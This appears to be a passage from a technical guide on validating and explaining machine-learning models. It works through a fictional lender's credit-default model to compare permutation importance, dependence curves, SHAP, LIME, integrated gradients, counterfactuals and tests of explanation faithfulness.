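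The joint result of 0.74 is also lower than the 0.77 from shuffling utilisation in the original model, so the refitted model depends more on card use than the original did. This can happen when trees can split on either of two columns. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) found that random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, made extra splits on a strongly correlated pair of features.

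*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example for the software library scikit-learn, shows the same problem on real data. A random forest classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any one input lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The example groups the inputs by how similarly they rank the tumours, keeps one from each group and retrains the forest, which again reaches 97%. The inputs' importance is then easier to rank, but the ranking applies to the retrained model. A validator who has to report on the existing model can instead shuffle each group as a unit. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, has released code for this, described in its *feature importance and explainability*.

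Correlation between inputs can also make them look more important than they are. Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which five inputs had equal effects on the outcome, and gave two of them a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above another input with a 20% larger effect. In linear regressions, the inputs ranked in the correct order.

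Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation. Shuffling one of two related inputs creates cases unlike any in the training data. In a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy, it produces records of pregnant men. For the lender, it produces applicants who have used all their card limits but make no debt repayments. The model never learned what to predict for such people, so its output may change sharply, and the formula counts the resulting errors as importance.

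Several remedies keep the altered cases realistic. The method of Borgonovo and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, works as follows:

1. Convert each input to a bell-curve scale according to its rank.
2. Predict each input from all the others, and record the part the prediction misses.
3. Shuffle only that unexplained part among the cases and add it back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the original units.

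The new cases provably follow the same distribution as the real ones if a bell-curve pattern of dependence (a Gaussian copula) describes how the inputs are related. Another option is to drop an input, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls.

Neither remedy solves the lender's problem with its duplicate input, because both measure what an input adds beyond the others, and a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain the model. Retraining shows whether the lender needs information about card use at all, while shuffling the pair in the existing model shows how much that model depends on this information.

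### Partial dependence and individual curves

An importance score has no direction. An input that raises risk and one that lowers it can have the same score, so the other three expectations need a different test. Partial dependence measures how the average prediction changes as one input changes:

PD_j(v) = average over all cases of f(x with input j set to v)

To calculate it for two missed payments, the validator sets that input to 2 for all 5,000 test applicants, leaves their other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for each value gives a curve. Suppose the lender's curve is 9% at no missed payments, 14% at one, 20% at two, 26% at three and 23% at four. The fall between three and four missed payments contradicts the second expectation.

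A partial dependence curve can also be flat when the input matters a great deal, because opposite effects cancel out in the average. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases in which an input pushed the outcome up for about half of the cases and down just as steeply for the rest. A boosted model learned the pattern, but its partial dependence curve was almost flat.

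Their remedy was to draw a separate curve for every case, which they call an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICE_ij(v) = f(x_i with input j set to v)

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the simulation, the individual curves formed two crossing bundles, one rising and one falling. Curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's starting value so that they all start at zero. They did this for a model of Boston house prices. On average, a neighbourhood's housing age had almost no effect on predicted prices, but older housing raised them where homes had many rooms and lowered them where homes had few.

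The lender's fourth expectation concerns a difference of this kind. The partial dependence curve for card utilisation rises by only one percentage point across its range. When the validator colours the individual curves by debt-to-income ratio, those for heavily indebted applicants rise by four or five points and the rest stay nearly flat, as the credit staff expected.

ICE curves are also the right test for the criterion on missed payments, because it applies to each applicant and not just to the average. The validator counts how many of the 5,000 curves ever fall. Suppose 3,900 fall between three and four missed payments, and another 40 fall between one and two, where the average curve rises. The model fails the criterion, so the approval committee must decide whether to launch it.

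Like permutation importance, both methods are less reliable when inputs are related. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends using them mainly when inputs are independent, since otherwise they can include combinations of values that would almost never occur. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the data support it. To do this, the validator needs to estimate which values are plausible for each applicant.

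### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid the impossible cases. ALE measures how predictions respond to small changes in an input, made only to cases that already have a similar value. For card utilisation, the validator would:

1. Sort the applicants by utilisation and divide them into bins of equal size.
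2. Predict each applicant's risk twice, with utilisation at the lower edge of the bin and then at the upper edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean over all applicants is zero.

As a formula, with z_k as the upper edge of bin k and n_k as the number of cases in it:

ALE_j(v) = Σ (1/n_k) Σ [f(x_i with j at z_k) − f(x_i with j at z_(k−1))] − constant

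The first sum covers the bins up to the one containing v, and the second covers the cases in each bin. If the first three averages are +0.1, +0.3 and +0.8 percentage points, the curve reaches 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 before shifting. The method might move an applicant at 65% utilisation to 60% and 70%, but never to zero.

The choice of method can change what a validator concludes about a model. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network on two years of hourly bike rentals in Washington, DC, using 11 related inputs that included the month, the temperature and how warm it felt. The partial dependence curve showed predicted rentals rising even when it felt hotter than 40°C, while the ALE curve for the same network showed them peaking at about 26°C and then falling. A validator who saw only the partial dependence curve would have reported a fault that the network probably did not have.

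Agreement with common sense is weak evidence that a method is accurate, because validators use these methods partly to find where a model departs from common sense. Simulations by Apley and Zhu are more convincing because they knew the true effects. They trained 50 neural networks on fresh samples with two strongly correlated inputs. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use.

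ALE also requires fewer predictions. For 10,000 applicants and 50 values of an input, partial dependence needs 500,000 predictions and ALE needs 20,000.

People often misread an ALE curve as the path one applicant would follow. Apley and Zhu warn against this when inputs are strongly related, because each part of the curve comes from different people. The curve also averages effects within each bin, so opposite effects can cancel out. Very narrow bins make the curve noisy. The lender would use ALE to check the usual direction of an effect and ICE curves to look for exceptions.

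### Global surrogate models

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one across all its cases. It gives the validator an approximate set of rules for the whole model. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, which uses car insurance pricing as its example, describes three steps for building one: train the complex model, record its predictions on a new dataset, and train a readable model to reproduce those predictions rather than the customers' actual outcomes.

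The usual measure of the match is R², with s(x) as the surrogate's prediction:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − s(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average f)²

A surrogate that copies the model perfectly has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. Suppose a small decision tree imitates the default model with an R² of 0.92. Much of that score may come from applicants who are obviously safe or obviously risky, and the tree may still be a poor guide to the cases that people dispute. The validator should therefore also count how often the tree and the model fall on opposite sides of the 20% cutoff, particularly for applicants near it.

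Auditors without access to a system sometimes train a stand-in model on its recorded decisions and apply explanation methods to that model. Rawal and colleagues repeated such an audit of Amazon's product ranking, which the news organisation The Markup had investigated using scraped listings. They trained five stand-ins, which predicted Amazon's rankings with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72. For the stand-in with The Markup's settings, SHAP ranked "brand is amazon" first and product reviews second. A random forest with default settings was just as accurate but gave different feature importances.

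Amazon could therefore have answered the audit by choosing another stand-in. Rawal and colleagues' own method, which works directly from the recorded decisions, also rated "brand is amazon" most important, which gives that finding some independent support. It rated "sold by amazon" as important too, which the stand-ins had not shown. But the method measures how well an input predicts the ranking, so "sold by amazon" might score highly only because it tends to accompany something else that Amazon's system uses. Settling this would require changing the seller while holding everything else fixed, and only Amazon can run that test.

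### Effects with the wrong sign

Apley and Zhu write that a counterintuitive effect means either the model is unreliable or someone has discovered something new. A third possibility is that the model has learned a real pattern that would be dangerous to act on.

The best-known case began in the 1990s, when researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A separate model with readable rules, trained on the same data, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that this pattern arose because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably learned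 the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data, which covered about 14,000 patients, using an additive model whose curves doctors could read. The asthma effect appeared again, and chest pain and heart disease also seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. Accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault, because asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the model predicted their survival correctly.

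People who knew how hospitals treated these patients confirmed the suspicion with evidence from outside the model. The lender's validator should likewise ask what happened to borrowers between the decision and the outcome. If staff gave payment holidays to everyone with a very high debt ratio, those borrowers might default less often, and the model could learn that heavy debt is safe. The validator could compare borrowers with similar debt who did and did not get a payment holiday. If heavy debt is linked to more defaults among those who did not get one, the payment holidays are a likely cause of the pattern in the model.

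### Leaked information about the outcome

An input leaks when it contains information about the outcome that would not be available when a real decision is made. Suppose the lender adds "number of phone calls to the customer", and AUC jumps from 0.78 to 0.93. Shuffling the new input lowers AUC to 0.70, and no other input matters much. Such a large improvement from one input may be a sign of leakage, but it could also be genuine.

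Checking dates usually shows whether there is a leak. The validator finds that most of the calls came from the collections team after borrowers had fallen behind. When the validator counts only the calls made before each application and refits the model, AUC returns to 0.78, which confirms the leak.

Leaks are harder to find in images, which have no named columns. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Researchers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so any sign of an image's origin indicated the diagnosis. The models DeGrave and colleagues trained on data combined in this way had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but in the 0.70s on images from other sources.

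The drop showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient, which shifted the predictions even though the lungs had not changed. This is much stronger evidence that the model used the letters than a highlighted region, which might contain them by chance.

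### Proxies for protected traits

A model can treat groups differently without using a protected trait, as Alcarva's lending regression did, because other inputs can stand in for the trait, alone or in combination.

Suppose the invented lender wants to add an applicant's postcode. The validator can investigate it as a possible proxy for ethnicity in three steps:

1. Train a separate model to predict ethnicity from postcode. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that postcode contains little information about it, but here the result is 0.74.
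2. Shuffle postcode in the default model and compare approval rates. Before shuffling, the model approves 71% of the majority group and 60% of a minority group. Afterwards, it approves 69% and 66%.
3. Refit the model without postcode. AUC falls by only 0.002.

The first result shows only that postcode could act as a proxy. The second shows that the model uses postcode in a way that widens the gap, and the third shows that the lender gains almost nothing from using it. A combination such as postcode and occupation may be a stronger proxy than either input alone, so the validator should repeat the first step with all the inputs together.

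Many lenders hold no data on ethnicity. They would have to estimate it or rely on customers who volunteer it, and the evidence would be weaker if the estimates were wrong or the volunteers were not typical of the lender's customers.

### Odd behaviour where data are thin

The fall in predicted risk between three and four missed payments still needs an explanation. The validator finds that the training data includes only 12 borrowers with four missed payments, two of whom defaulted. That is 17%, well below the rate for borrowers with three. But if the true rate were 30%, a group of 12 would have two or fewer defaults about a quarter of the time.

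Molnar and colleagues note that model uncertainty is likely to be high where there are few real cases, and that global methods can give predictions there the same weight as any others. A count of cases printed beneath each curve shows where the data are sparse. The validator also refits the model on 50 random resamples of the training data. The curves nearly coincide up to three missed payments, but at four they range from 15% to 38%, so the model's predictions for these applicants are unstable.

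This confirms that the fall is unreliable but doesn't show that risk rises. Refitting with a monotonic constraint leaves AUC at 0.78, but that proves little because 12 borrowers can hardly affect AUC. The lender needs other evidence, such as older loans or a credit bureau's records. If the default rate in those larger samples keeps rising from three missed payments to four, the lender has a good reason to impose the constraint.

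## Explaining individual decisions

Importance rankings and dependence curves show how the fictional lender's loan-default model treats applicants in general, but a loan officer who has to justify a refusal needs an explanation of that particular case.

Suppose an applicant missed two payments in the past year, spends 45% of monthly income on debt repayments and uses 60% of their card limits. The model predicts a 30% chance of default, so the lender declines the application. The average prediction for all applicants is 10%. A feature attribution divides the gap of 20 percentage points among the three inputs.

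### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. To apply it to a model, an analyst treats the inputs as the contributors and the prediction as the proceeds. The analyst then needs the model's average prediction given only some of the applicant's details. For missed payments alone, the analyst keeps the applicant's two missed payments, takes the other two inputs from other applicants, and averages the predictions.

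The invented applicant's results are as follows, with M for missed payments, D for the debt-to-income ratio and U for card utilisation:

| Known inputs | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| M | 0.18 |
| D | 0.14 |
| U | 0.12 |
| M and D | 0.26 |
| D and U | 0.18 |
| M and U | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.30 |

The contribution of an input depends on what the model already has. Missed payments add 0.08 if they come first (0.10 to 0.18) but 0.12 if they come after the debt ratio (0.14 to 0.26). Shapley's rule averages the contribution over every possible order:

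φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S contains none or both of the other inputs, and 1/6 when it contains one. The applicant's values are:

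- M: 1/3 × (0.18 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.26 − 0.14) + 1/6 × (0.20 − 0.12) + 1/3 × (0.30 − 0.18) = 0.10
- D: 1/3 × (0.14 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.26 − 0.18) + 1/6 × (0.18 − 0.12) + 1/3 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.07
- U: 1/3 × (0.12 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.20 − 0.18) + 1/6 × (0.18 − 0.14) + 1/3 × (0.30 − 0.26) = 0.03

They add up to the gap of 0.20. Missed payments account for half of it.

Separating out the interactions may make it easier to see where the numbers come from. Alone, the three inputs add 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Missed payments and debt together add 0.04 more than the sum of their separate effects, and debt and utilisation together add 0.02 more. The rule splits each extra amount equally between the two inputs, so debt, for example, gets 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07.

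People seem to find an equal split natural, at least in simple cases. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small model in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's disease risk. When asked to divide the increase between the two symptoms, participants most often split it equally.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) also supports the rule mathematically, by proving that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The starting average and the attributions must add up to the prediction. An absent input must get an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other inputs, that input's attribution must not fall.

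The proof takes the table of averages as given, but an analyst can fill in that table in several ways. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several methods based on Shapley values and found that they gave significantly different attributions for the same prediction, even when computed exactly.

### How SHAP estimates the values

Three inputs require eight averages, but 30 inputs would require more than a billion. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, makes the calculation practical. KernelSHAP, its version for any type of model, works as follows:

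1. Draw random sets of inputs.
2. For each set, keep the applicant's values for those inputs, fill in the rest from a comparison group, and average the model's predictions.
3. Give each set the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.
4. Fit a linear regression to the averages, with one coefficient per input. Force it to match the averages for no inputs and for all inputs exactly.

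The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large sets, which come closest to isolating a single input. With ten inputs, a set of one gets a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014. With the lender's three inputs, every set except the empty and full ones has the same weight, and the regression returns exactly 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03.

When there are too many sets to try them all, the results vary from run to run. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) presents ways to estimate this uncertainty and detect when the values have settled. With these, the lender could keep sampling until it is clear which input ranks first. More sampling will not help much if a vendor's model returns only "approve" or "decline". As Rawal and colleagues point out, methods that alter inputs assume that the output usually changes when a few inputs do, but a yes-or-no answer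 often stays the same.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling sets of inputs, but it works only on models made of decision trees. When an input is in the set, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch at each split on that input. When the input is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It sends all the sets down the tree together instead of repeating this for each one, and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each branch. If a model adds up the outputs of its trees, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its values for the individual trees, so the software can handle the trees one at a time.

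For a model with n inputs and T trees, each with up to L leaves and a maximum depth of D, a direct calculation takes time proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ, and TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T × L × D². With 100 inputs and trees ten levels deep, 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number and D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the factor D² to D.

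A boosted model for yes-or-no outcomes usually adds up its trees' outputs in log-odds, so by default its SHAP values add up to log-odds too. Converting them to percentages is not straightforward, because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of two equally likely predictions with log-odds of 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which converts to 88%, but the two probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. To get each feature's contribution to the applicant's prediction in percentage points, the lender has to set the software to explain probabilities from the start.

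### Choosing the comparison group

The applicant's shares add up to the 20-point difference between the applicant's 30% and the 10% average for all applicants. If recently approved applicants average 6%, the shares in a comparison with them must add up to 24 points, and any of the shares may change.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes the whole training set as a natural and interpretable choice of comparison group. Each applicant's explanation then starts from the same average, so a validator can compare them. But the group includes people the lender would decline, and comparing one declined applicant with other declined applicants can hide what they have in common.

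In Merrick and Taly's example, which uses data from the online lender Lending Club, a model gave a high-income borrower a predicted risk of 0.28, too high for approval. Compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, recent accounts contributed 0.11 and the other three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Anyone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would conclude that credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio played no part in the rejection.

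Comparison with approved applicants therefore answers a declined customer's question better, but the lender must still choose which approved applicants to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They selected the 50 at random, then by similarity to the applicant as measured by the model's trees. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for the decline for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed the leading reason for only about 7%, so in this experiment the choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors.

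The largest change of this kind involved an applicant with a seriously overdue account who was using 53% of their credit limit. Compared with the random group, which also averaged 53%, card use hardly counted and the overdue account was by far the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limit on average. Compared with that group, card use contributed 1.14 in log-odds and missed payments 0.61. Both explanations describe the model correctly. Comparing an applicant with close matches tends to hide a problem they share, which is a serious drawback if that problem is the main reason for the refusal.

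On the other hand, comparing a person with similar people can make the explanation more useful. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that customers with new accounts and no mortgage learn more from a comparison with people in a similar position than from one with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts.

The invented lender could reasonably compare an applicant with all applicants in validation work, and with a random sample of recently approved applicants when answering customers. The sample should be recent because people approved under an old cutoff may differ considerably from those who would be approved today.

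The size of the comparison sample also affects the explanation. In a model of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly used 100 comparison cases and put the contribution of the hour of day between −36 and +15 rentals. With the full test set, the range narrowed to between 0 and 5. The average was misleading because the hour had the largest effect in over 60% of the individual comparisons but raised the prediction in some and lowered it in others. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also warns that repeated runs with different comparison samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction. The lender should therefore store the sample with its other explanation settings.

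### Filling in absent inputs

The second choice is how to fill in the missing inputs. The analyst can draw them independently of the applicant's known details, or only from people who resemble the applicant in those details. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, but assumed independence in KernelSHAP as a simplification.

Like permutation importance, filling in inputs independently can create unrealistic people, such as someone with the applicant's heavy debt repayments and another person's unused credit cards. Filling them in according to the correlations between inputs avoids this, but can attribute part of the decision to an input that the model ignores.

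Merrick and Taly show this with a hypothetical removal company whose hiring model recommends all men and no women. In the company's data, 90% of applicants are men and everyone recorded as a good lifter is a man. For a man who is a good lifter, filling in missing features by correlation attributes 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. Filling them in independently attributes 0.10 to sex and zero to lifting ability. Only the second result shows that the model discriminates by sex alone.

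*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about which approach should be the default. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling for almost all purposes, because preserving correlations confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer to preserve correlations in risk management, because otherwise the attributions depend on predictions for cases that never occur.

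Independent filling is better for a validator who needs to know whether the model uses an input, because an input that the model ignores always gets zero. Preserving correlations suits an analyst who wants to infer an applicant's likely prediction in the real population from their details. It also takes more work, because the analyst has to estimate how the inputs vary together, and few real applicants may match on more than a handful of details.

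TreeSHAP is available in both forms. The version that weights branches by training cases roughly preserves correlations and does not use a separate comparison group. A lender that wants to compare customers with recently approved applicants needs the independent version.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME. To use it on the declined applicant, the lender would:

1. Create several thousand copies of the application with randomly altered inputs.
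2. Run the default model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, using only a few of the inputs if there are many.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input, π(z) is the weight given to that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For instance, a coefficient might show that, for applicants similar to this one, each extra percentage point of debt ratio raises predicted risk by 0.8 points.

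KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with different weights and no penalty. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, so its coefficients do not necessarily add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. LIME's penalty can still help a developer see which five words in a long letter mattered most.

Each run of LIME draws new random copies, so the coefficients change, and two inputs of similar importance may swap places in the ranking. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting process has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A validator can repeat the run with 20 different random seeds and increase the number of copies until the ranking stops changing.

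Generating more copies does not settle how large the neighbourhood should be. Suppose the lender's trees have no splits on debt ratio between 42% and 48%, but several between 35% and 40%. In a narrow neighbourhood around the applicant's 45%, predicted risk stays flat as the debt ratio changes, so LIME gives it a coefficient near zero. In a wide neighbourhood that includes the lower splits, debt ratio has a clear effect. Both results are accurate for their range. The wide one is more relevant to someone who wants to reach the 20% cutoff, but a straight line may fit the model poorly over that distance. For this reason, Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, reject LIME for explaining refusals when the applicant is far from an approved one (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022).

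### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the applicant's values can be misleading where the model's output has levelled off. For example, if predicted risk stops rising once the debt ratio reaches 40%, the gradient at 45% is zero, even though debt has already raised the prediction a great deal.

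The method therefore adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real case x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move from the baseline to the real case. In practice, software computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line between them, averages the results for each input, and multiplies each average by that input's change from the baseline. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from a small error that depends on the number of points.

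The baseline serves the same purpose as SHAP's comparison group and matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for both inputs, each gets half the credit. If it is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit because only that input differs from its baseline value.

A baseline of zeros is common, but it doesn't always represent "no information". In images, zero usually means black. A black pixel then gets an attribution of zero however much it affects the output, because x_i − x′_i is zero. One remedy is expected gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from real data.

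The invented lender couldn't use integrated gradients on its tree-based default model. A tree's output changes in steps and is flat between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The method would suit the neural network that sorts the lender's post. With a blank letter as the baseline, it could show which words led the network to send a letter to a particular inbox. The method requires access to the network's gradients, which vendors that host their own models often don't provide.

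### Counterfactual explanations

Shapley values do not show an applicant what to change. If the lender reruns the model with a debt ratio of 33% and leaves everything else the same, predicted risk falls from 0.30 to 0.19, which is below the cutoff. Subtracting the debt ratio's share of 0.07 from 0.30 gives 0.23, which wrongly suggests that reducing debt could not get the applicant below the cutoff. The share is an average over different orders and other people's debt ratios, so it does not predict the effect of this particular change.

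A counterfactual explanation looks for such a change directly. For the default model, the search is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.20 and x′ in A

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, d is the distance between them, and A is the set of changes the lender allows. A common way to measure distance is to divide the change in each input by that input's typical spread and add up the results.

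The invented applicant has two options that each change one input. Predicted risk would be 0.17 with no missed payments, or 0.19 with the debt ratio cut from 45% to 33%. Which option is closer depends on the typical spread used to scale each input. If the spread is 1 for missed payments and 12 percentage points for the debt ratio, the distances are 2 and 1, and the search picks the lower debt ratio. If the spread for the debt ratio is 5 points instead, its distance rises to 2.4 and the search picks no missed payments.

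The applicant can bring about only the change in debt. Nobody can undo a missed payment, although the count will fall as the missed payments become more than a year old. The lender should therefore exclude from A any changes to past payments. Nair and colleagues similarly suggest searching for the nearest approval using only the inputs an applicant can readily change.

For someone who earns $4,000 a month, the change means reducing debt repayments from $1,800 to $1,320. An applicant who did this by paying off credit cards would also lower their utilisation, so predicted risk might fall further than 0.19. Spreading the same debt over a longer loan would also reduce the ratio, and the model would score that reduction the same way. The counterfactual correctly describes the model, but it doesn't show that the applicant would be more likely to repay.

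Searches for the smallest change also tend to stop just inside the boundary. Nair and colleagues note that this boundary is uncertain because a lender estimates it from data, and a refitted model might put the same applicant's risk at 21%. The lender could leave some margin by searching for a predicted risk of 18%, though the applicant would then have to change more. The lender should also not present the result as a promise, since the model or cutoff may change before the applicant tries again.

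The lender can check every reasonable combination of three inputs, but with dozens it needs a search algorithm, which may find different answers from different starting points. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may suit ordinary consumers better than technical explanations, and give the example of telling someone that a mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt.

### Comparing the methods

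These methods can disagree about the same prediction, and a developer can deliberately build a model for which SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations. The uses in the table therefore depend on the organisation also testing its explanations.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Repeatability | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Ability to run the model on altered inputs | Hundreds of model runs or more | Varies unless the sampled sets and comparison group are fixed | Dividing a prediction among inputs when the model isn't made of trees |
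| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | Usually a fraction of a second | Same result each time with the same settings and comparison group | Boosted trees and random forests, especially for many cases |
| LIME | Ability to run the model on altered inputs | Often thousands of model runs | Varies with the random copies; also depends on neighbourhood size | A developer's quick look at a case with many inputs, such as text |
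| Integrated gradients | The model's gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Same result each time with the same baseline and number of points | Neural networks that the organisation runs itself |
| Counterfactual | Ability to run the model on altered inputs | A few runs to many thousands, depending on the search | Same result if the search is exhaustive; otherwise may vary | Showing someone a change that would alter the decision |

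## Testing whether the explanations are accurate and stable

A chart that shows missed payments as the main reason for refusing a loan will look right to most loan officers, whether or not the model relied on missed payments. A lender can eventually check a predicted default against what the borrower did, but it can't check an explanation the same way because it has no record of the model's true reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of explanation techniques and note that no measure of an explanation's correctness is universally accepted.

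Validators therefore use indirect tests of two properties, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, including its mistakes. An explanation of the pneumonia model that showed asthma lowering the risk of death would be faithful, even though that pattern is medically misleading. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the case changes slightly or the method is run again. A method that attributed every refusal to missed payments would be stable, but its explanations would often be unfaithful to the model.

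### Deletion and insertion

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the prediction fastest. In a deletion test, the validator removes the inputs one at a time, starting from the top, and records the prediction after each removal. As in the Shapley calculation, "removing" an input means filling it in from other applicants and averaging the predictions. The score is the mean area under the resulting curve:

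area = (1/n) × [½f₀ + f₁ + … + fₙ₋₁ + ½fₙ]

Here n is the number of inputs and f_k is the prediction after k removals. When the original prediction is high, a smaller area is better.

For the invented applicant with a 30% predicted risk, SHAP ranked missed payments (M) first, the debt-to-income ratio (D) second and card utilisation (U) third. Removing them in that order lowers the prediction from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.12 and then 0.10, giving an area under the curve of 0.167. The reverse order gives 0.30, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.10, with an area of 0.213. SHAP's ranking is the best of the six possible orders because it has the smallest area, but D, M, U is close at 0.173.

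An insertion test starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's real values, so a larger area is better. SHAP's order scores 0.213, and the order D, M, U scores 0.200.

The results of both tests depend on how the validator fills in the removed inputs. Filling in each input independently of the others can create unrealistic applicants, and the model's odd behaviour on them can give a good explanation a poor score. The tests also favour SHAP when they use the same averages that SHAP used. Repeating the tests with values from similar applicants shows whether the results depend on how the inputs were filled in.

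An area of 0.167 means little without something to compare it with. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compare each explanation with random orders, using a score they call pertinence:

pertinence = average, over random orders, of the share of steps at which the explanation's curve is strictly lower

A team that includes researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo tested eight explanation methods on graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things such as accounts linked by payments. The team stopped removing inputs once the model's decision changed. A random ranking should score about 0.5. When the task was to classify individual points in a network, integrated gradients scored 0.94 for its ranking of features, while GraphMask, a method designed for graphs, scored 0.52.

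### Retraining without the top inputs

Another test removes inputs before training, so the model never has to handle cases unlike those it learned from. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a version called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). For each case in the training and test data, the validator replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with an uninformative value, such as the average. A new model then trains on the altered data:

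drop = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

Suppose the lender blanks each applicant's top-ranked input, and AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.70. Blanking a random input lowers it only to 0.75. The inputs ranked highest in the explanations therefore matter more than average.

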